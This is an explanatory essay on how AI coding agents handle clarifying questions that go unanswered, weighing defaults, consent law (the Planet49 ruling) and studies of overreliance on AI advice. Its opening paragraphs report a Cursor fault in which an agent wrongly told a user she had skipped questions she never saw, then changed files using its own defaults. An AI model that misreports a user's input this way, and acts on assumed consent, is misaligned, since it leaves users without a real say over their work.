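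A Cursor employee confirmed the fault. When the connection dropped, the program closed the waiting question with an empty result and gave the agent the same text it used for a deliberate skip. The agent should treat the two differently, because a user who clicks "Skip" has had the chance to read the question and has chosen to leave it to the agent, while a user whose connection drops may never have seen it. Another user described returning to a computer that had gone to sleep and finding the questions still on the screen, although the agent had already said that the user skipped them, gone ahead with its defaults and changed the files.

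Baillie asked for a separate message for questions that time out. Cursor instead removed the known cause in version 3.10 by making the agent keep waiting and leaving the question open if the connection drops. If this works, it protects the user better than a more accurate message would. But if another fault closed a question in the same way, the agent still couldn't tell that from a deliberate skip.

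An earlier fix hadn't reached everyone. In *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a forum thread from June, a Cursor employee wrote that recent versions no longer skipped questions after a time limit, which suggests that some of the skipping had been intentional. The user who started the thread then tried leaving the question alone, typing part of an answer, and selecting an option without confirming it. Each attempt ended with the skip message. Cursor discarded an unconfirmed selection that Claude Code's optional time limit would have used as the answer.

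### The Planet49 ruling

European law has dealt with a similar ambiguity in consent to cookies, the small files that websites store on people's devices. The German company Planet49 ran an online lottery whose entry form had an already ticked box allowing cookies that tracked people's behaviour. In its 2019 *Planet49* ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that leaving the box ticked wasn't valid consent. Consent requires an active step, and the court noted that someone who leaves a box ticked may not have read the text beside it or even noticed the box. Pressing the button to enter the lottery didn't count as consent to the cookies either.

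The same reasoning applies to an agent that treats silence as approval. The agent can't tell whether the user agreed, overlooked the question or was away. It has even weaker evidence of agreement than Planet49 had, since everyone who entered the company's lottery had at least filled in a form and pressed a button.

The comparison works less well for deciding what the agent should do next. If someone hasn't consented to a cookie, the company can leave it out, and only the company might be worse off. The renaming agent has no such harmless option, because keeping the name, removing it and waiting all have drawbacks for the user. People who enter a lottery also haven't asked anyone to track them, whereas she asked for the work, so the agent has some authority to fill in a detail of it.

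The ruling is more relevant when the agent asks for permission to do something beyond the job, such as sending project files to an outside service. If nobody replies, the agent should treat that as a refusal. The ruling concerns privacy law, so it doesn't make a time limit on an ordinary software question illegal.

### What each alternative costs

Suppose the renaming is part of a three-hour job that the user starts at 6 p.m. before going home. The agent asks about the old name five minutes later, but she doesn't see the question until 9 the next morning. Only 20 minutes of the work depends on her answer. The table uses the made-up repair costs from the earlier example.

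| What the agent does overnight | What she finds at 9 a.m. | If nobody needs the old name | If her customer needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | A question and nearly three hours of work left | Job finishes at 11:55 | Job finishes at 11:55 |
| Does the rest of the work | A question and 20 minutes of work left | Job finishes at 9:20 | Job finishes at 9:20 |
| Keeps the old name | A finished job | 10 minutes to remove it | Nothing to fix |
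| Removes it in a draft and flags the choice | A finished draft | Nothing to fix | 20 minutes to restore it, if she reads the note |
| Removes it from the live system and flags the choice | A finished job | Nothing to fix | 300 minutes of repairs |

Waiting is the only one of these options that rules out building on a wrong guess, but it wastes most of the night. The delay may not matter if she has other work to do in the morning. It matters more if the agent has another question an hour further into the job, because it could then stop again while she is at lunch.

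An agent can avoid most of that delay by carrying on with other work. OpenAI began testing questions that allow this in Codex in September 2026. *Codex CLI v0.153.0-alpha.3 & alpha.4* (2026) describes a tool that sends the user one or more questions and lets Codex continue at once, with the reply arriving in a later turn. In one example, the user asks Codex to reorganise the login code and update the documentation. Codex asks whether the documentation is for internal or public readers, reorganises the code while it waits, and writes the documentation after the user answers. If the next step depends on the answer, Codex should use an ordinary question and wait.

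According to *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154*, the screen for these questions also shows how many are waiting and lets the user answer, postpone or skip each one. New questions still have a countdown, but it stops when she opens the question or starts typing, which would have saved Baillie's half-written answer. The article's example of a suitable question is whether renamed code should stay compatible with the old name.

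The agent has to work out which parts of the job depend on the answer, and it can easily miss some. The renaming agent might put off changing the code that reads orders but still write tests and customer instructions that mention only the new name. If the user then says her customer needs the old name, the agent has to redo them. And if she still hasn't replied when the other work is finished, the agent faces the same choice as before.

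It can then keep the old name, a choice she can easily undo. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* similarly recommends that an agent running with nobody present take the most conservative reading and mark the decision with a comment in the code. But the article also warns that a user may not read such a comment in time, so the agent should also put the choice in its final message and say that she hadn't answered. Otherwise she might think she had approved it.

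Cautious choices can also add up. If the agent makes 20 of them overnight, each with a 90% chance of being unnecessary and each taking 10 minutes to clear up, she can expect to spend

20 × 0.9 × 10 = 180 minutes

removing things that nobody needed. In practice she may never get round to it, and the project will fill up with old names and settings that later developers are afraid to touch. For decisions where a wrong guess is cheap in either direction, the agent does better to take the likeliest answer and flag it.

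On a live system, the user may see the flagged choice too late. If the agent removes the name at 9 p.m., her customer's orders could fail for twelve hours before she reads the agent's explanation.

For the renaming job, the agent should probably combine two of these approaches. It can leave the question open while it does everything that doesn't depend on the answer, then keep the old name if the user still hasn't replied by the end. The user comes back to a finished job and can still choose removal. Some questions have no safe default. If the agent doesn't know which of two customers should receive a refund, it can prepare everything else, but it has to hold the payment until the user replies.

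## Ways of offering a default that leave the choice with the user

A user who replies promptly can still accept a wrong default without thinking. Several changes to the question might make that less likely while still saving her some effort. Most of the experiments tested these changes with AI advice about subjects such as meals, incomes and shopping. Two used clarifying questions, but neither compared a recommended option with one that wasn't marked as recommended.

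### Answering before seeing the agent's guess

The agent can ask for the user's answer before showing its own. For example, if it asks whether to keep an old name and the user types "keep it, a customer needs it", she has already thought of the customer by the time she sees the agent's recommendation to remove the name.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had missed something visible in the picture, much as the renaming agent misses a customer the user knows about. Some designs showed people the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Three slower designs made them answer first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

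When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately agreed with it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. With the three slower designs, people agreed with it 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. People without any AI found it 49% of the time, so the slower designs undid only part of the harm. Results for the three slower designs didn't differ significantly, so answering first may be no better than a click or a short wait.

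Across all the meals, people were about equally accurate with the slower designs (57%) and the faster ones (56%). Since the slower designs helped when the AI was wrong, they probably hurt accuracy slightly when it was right. People rated the slower designs as more complex but not more difficult. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, the slower designs clearly helped only people who enjoy mental effort when the AI was wrong. Users who tend to click through questions may therefore benefit least.

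People seem more likely to keep their first answer when they are sure of it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered questions, rated their confidence and then saw an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they switched to its answer 82% of the time when they had been least confident and 36% when most confident. This was an exploratory analysis of a small group, but it is encouraging for the renaming case, because a user who remembers her customer would be confident.

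How the agent disagrees may also matter. Earlier research found that people follow wrong advice less often once they have made their own decision. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) found no such benefit when the AI explained why its answer was better than the one the person had just given. Such explanations may have been more persuasive because they addressed the person's own choice.

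An agent that argues like this would often be arguing against a correct answer. Suppose there are two options, the agent's guess is right 80% of the time, the user's answer is right 92% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 25 questions in 100, and the user will be right on about 18 of those. It is safer for the agent to report what it found than to try to change the user's mind.

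A default also saves the user much less effort if they answer before seeing it, because they have already worked out an answer themselves. Asking users to answer first is probably worthwhile only when a mistake would be serious.

A quicker alternative is to show the recommendation below the facts and options. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people judged four products from Amazon. They read an AI summary of customer reviews either before or after a set of actual reviews. The summary had more influence when it came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. People often underestimated how much the summary had affected them. These results may not carry over from judging products to making decisions about software, but putting the recommendation last takes the user hardly any extra time. Codex's instructions call for the recommended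 option to come first.

### Reasons for and against each option

The agent can state a benefit and a drawback for every option. In the renaming case, removing the old name breaks any software that still sends it, and mentioning this drawback may remind the user that such software exists.

Zheng and colleagues used this format in their clarifying questions, and people still became less careful about the recommendations that followed. The format may still have helped people answer the questions, but the researchers didn't test the same questions without the benefits and drawbacks. People rated the questions' usefulness at about 8 out of 10.

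Experiments on AI advice in general have produced conflicting results. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people to use 20 personal characteristics to estimate how likely someone was to earn more than the median income. Some saw only an AI's estimate, while others saw only the evidence for and against a high income. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw the evidence took about 56 seconds per case, compared with 41 for those who saw the estimate. Another group had to click to see the evidence, and only 63% did so every time.

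*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) found that people made better decisions when they saw evidence for each option than when they saw a recommendation. They relied less on wrong advice and took about the same time. The task may explain some of the difference between this result and the earlier experiment's. Kornowicz points out that people in that experiment judged house prices from only six features, so they had less evidence to weigh.

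In both experiments, the evidence came from information already on the screen. A drawback mentioned in a clarifying question can also make the user think of something that isn't on the screen.

The agent could also ask the user to give reasons for each option before choosing. In *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016) asked people to imagine renting a flat with 14 possible upgrades. Some people added the upgrades they wanted, and others removed those they didn't. Everyone read an explanation of how the default was meant to influence them. With the explanation alone, people took 4.4 more upgrades when the upgrades were the default. The difference fell to 2.4 when people also had to note, before choosing, why they might prefer the standard or the upgraded version of each item.

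Writing 14 notes is tedious, but a clarifying question would need only one. The extra thinking time alone doesn't seem to explain the benefit. In a follow-up, Steffel and colleagues made some people spend at least 60 seconds considering their preferences, and the default had as much influence as before. So a countdown that stops the user from answering too quickly might annoy her without making her more careful.

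Explaining the default didn't help by itself either. Even with a sign explaining the default's purpose, 90% of people on a university campus took whipped cream on a free hot chocolate when it came by default, compared with 2% when they had to ask for it. *Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) found that a default in a form about future medical care still influenced people who had been told about it.

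### Showing confidence or evidence

If the agent says how sure it is, the user can focus on the doubtful cases. The evidence that this helps is mixed. In one of the faster designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested, the AI stated its confidence as a percentage whenever it was unsure, and people did no better than those who saw only the explanation. But Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's confidence score helped people judge when to trust it, and Zheng and colleagues cite one in which people relied less on a language model that expressed uncertainty in the first person.

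A percentage also leaves out what the agent is unsure about. If the agent says it is "90% sure that removal is safe", the renaming user can't tell whether the remaining doubt concerns the code, which she can't easily check, or other companies' software, which she may know about. "I searched only this project" is more useful because she then knows where to look for a mistake.

Showing evidence can do harm if it just makes a wrong answer more convincing. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers made decisions about tutoring, some with an AI's suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions did worse than people who didn't, whether the suggestion was only a label, included written reasoning or highlighted the relevant text. With a wrong label alone, tutors made the wrong decision about 66% of the time and online workers about 76%. Zheng and colleagues also describe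 research in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, while sources helped them reject wrong ones.

The renaming agent's evidence is true but incomplete, so seeing it won't help the user unless she also sees what it leaves out. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could find such gaps themselves. In the study, 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving a final judgement, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to consider what would happen if an important step failed, a third did both, and a fourth simply clicked to proceed.

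The paper recommends the exercise on assumptions because people who did it overlooked the fewest errors, with no increase in mental load. But they didn't overlook significantly fewer than people who just clicked, and their feedback was less accurate after adjustment for differences between people and tasks. Until there is better evidence, an agent should state its most important assumption itself instead of asking the user to find it.

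### Smaller changes to the options

An agent can label an option as recommended without preselecting it, so that the user has to choose before she can continue. This takes her one keystroke, and it should prevent some accidental acceptances and make the default feel less like the status quo. A user who trusts the label will still follow the recommendation.

Some forms come with values already filled in. The instructions for *Morae* (2025), an agent that operates software and pauses for the user's choices, require it to state any preset values and explain what accepting them would mean. If the user's request didn't settle the details, the agent must also ask for explicit confirmation. In the four-field form described earlier, the agent could point out that the user hasn't touched the field for removing the old name. She could read that in a few seconds, but if the agent did this for every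 harmless field, she would soon learn to skip the message.

Shuffling the options mainly helps the agent's maker measure how much more often users choose an option when it is listed first. Users who answer by habit may press the wrong key when the order changes, and options with a natural order, such as 30, 90 and 180 days, become harder to read. Order had only a small effect in Bing's data, so shuffling probably does little to reduce the influence of a labelled recommendation.

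Rejecting the default should also take no more work than accepting it. If the list includes the likely exceptions, the user can select "Keep it for certain customers" instead of typing it under "Other", which may make her less reluctant to disagree. A "None of these" option could lead to a short follow-up question. But when rejection is easier, people will also reject more defaults that are right, as they did in the experiment on emissions figures.

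### "No preference, you decide"

People who click on a recommended option may agree with it, or they may not care. A separate "No preference, you decide" answer lets the agent tell the two apart. If the user picks that answer, the agent can record that the user delegated the choice, list its decision among its assumptions, and change that decision later if it finds a better method. An accepted recommendation also becomes better evidence of what users want, because fewer people who don't care will click on it.

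An answer that lets the agent decide shouldn't also cover people who are unsure. In the human study for *Beyond expert users*, 25 people answered questions about ten features of a sweater, such as its neckline and material. They could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help with at least one feature. People then stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. An agent that treated "not sure" as permission to decide would have missed most of those preferences.

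This is one of the few studies to test a remedy directly on clarifying questions. It was small and counted any written preference as a success, so some people may have typed something only because they were asked a second time. Still, agents should offer "Not sure, explain" and "You decide" as separate choices, whereas Trail of Bits' instructions combine them into "Not sure - use default".

A "you decide" option will tempt some users who would have remembered something important if they had needed to choose. Some decisions are also too important to delegate with a single click. Sturgeon and colleagues tested assistants on major life decisions, with a simulated user who asks the assistant to decide and gives a reason, such as stress. The assistant scores well if it still returns the decision to the user. An agent can accept "you decide" for the format of a log file, but if the question is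 whether to delete customer records, it should keep them and tell the user that it did.

### When to offer a default at all

The agent can offer a default only where the user is unlikely to accept a wrong one, or where accepting it would do little harm, instead of changing how it presents every default. The table gives some rules of thumb.

| Question | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
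| A technical choice that is easy to undo | How to convert the old name | Recommend an option and give the reason |
| A technical fact the agent has checked | Which database the project uses | State it and let the user correct it |
| A personal preference | The tone of a notice to customers | Ask neutrally, unless the user has already stated a preference |
| A step that can't be undone | Deleting old customer records | Ask neutrally and wait |
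| A fact only the user knows | Whether a customer still uses the old name | Ask for the fact |

The advice on preferences conflicts with OpenAI's instructions for Codex, which tell it to recommend the option that fits the user's apparent goals. OpenAI's approach is reasonable when the request makes those goals clear. If the agent is only guessing what most people would like, it will be right less often, and it can't tell from a click whether it guessed correctly.

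Some questions belong in two rows. For example, changing how a database stores its records is a technical choice, but it may be impossible to undo. The stricter rule should then apply, because a wrong answer could cause far more trouble than a neutral question would. The agent can still recommend the cautious option, such as keeping the old records, since accepting that by mistake does little harm.

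The agent could also use its confidence to decide whether to offer a default. Kornowicz describes an experiment by Ma and colleagues (2023) in which people saw an AI's recommendation only when the AI was more likely to be right, and otherwise saw just its explanation. They thought more independently and relied less on wrong advice.

Suppose an agent asks 100 questions, and its best guess has a 95% chance of being right on 60 of them and a 60% chance on the other 40. If it always offers its guess as a default, about 19 defaults will be wrong, and users who accept half of the wrong ones will accept 9 or 10. If it offers a default only on the 60 it is more likely to get right, about three will be wrong, and users will accept one or two. They may trust defaults more because they see fewer of them, though even if they accept 80% of the wrong ones, they will accept only two or three. But they will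 have to answer the other 40 questions without a default, and they may get some of those wrong.

This works only if the agent's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it is right about 90% of the time when it says it is 90% sure. An agent can be well calibrated overall and still be much too confident about one kind of question. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions. It gets 76 of 80 right when the answer is in the code, but only 14 of 20 when the answer depends on outside software. That makes 90 out of 100, so the agent looks perfectly calibrated, even though it is wrong on 30% of the questions about outside software.

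The renaming agent could make this kind of mistake. It is confident because its search found nothing, but the search would have found nothing even if the customer existed. Before relying on its confidence, the agent should check whether its evidence could have shown that it was wrong. If not, it should ask a neutral question, however confident it is.

### The renaming question in three versions

The table shows a simple version of the agent's question and three ways to rewrite it.

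| Version | Question | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Original | What should I do with `cust_ref`? | Remove it (Recommended)<br>Keep it working |
| Cautious recommendation | What should I do with `cust_ref`? Nothing else in this project uses it, but I can't see outside software. | Remove it: less code to maintain, but breaks any software that still sends it<br>Keep it working: slightly more code, but easy to remove later (Recommended)<br>Keep it for certain customers: protects them, but breaks the software of any you forget to name |
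| Neutral question | Does any software outside this project still send `cust_ref`, or not? | Yes<br>No<br>Not sure, help me check |
| Fact first, then advice | The neutral question, followed if the answer is yes by: How should the system accept both names? | Convert the old name when an order arrives (Recommended: smallest change)<br>Accept either name throughout the code<br>Create a second version of the interface<br>No preference, you decide |

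In the cautious recommendation, the agent tells the user what it couldn't check, gives a drawback for each option, and recommends the answer that does less harm if she accepts it without thinking. If she does, the worst likely result is that she later spends ten minutes removing a name nobody needed. This version takes longer to read than the original, and its recommendation will be wrong more often, since most old names probably have no outside users.

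With the neutral question, the agent asks only for the fact it lacks. She has to think about her customers, but not about code. The question offers no default, and "or not" makes it easier to answer either way. If she isn't sure, the agent can suggest searching recent orders for the old name, and can keep that name working until she has done so.

The last version adds a recommendation on the technical method, where the agent knows more than she does. She sees the second question only if it matters. This version is probably best for the renaming case if she is at her desk, since the extra exchange takes little time compared with five hours of repairs. If the question is one of several on a form that she may skim, the cautious recommendation is safer than the original because it doesn't depend on her full attention.

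None of these versions makes her more likely to check the finished work, and answering questions may make her check it less. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant do extra checks on the parts its questions covered. Here, the agent could send test orders and refunds under both names before it reports that `cust_ref` still works.
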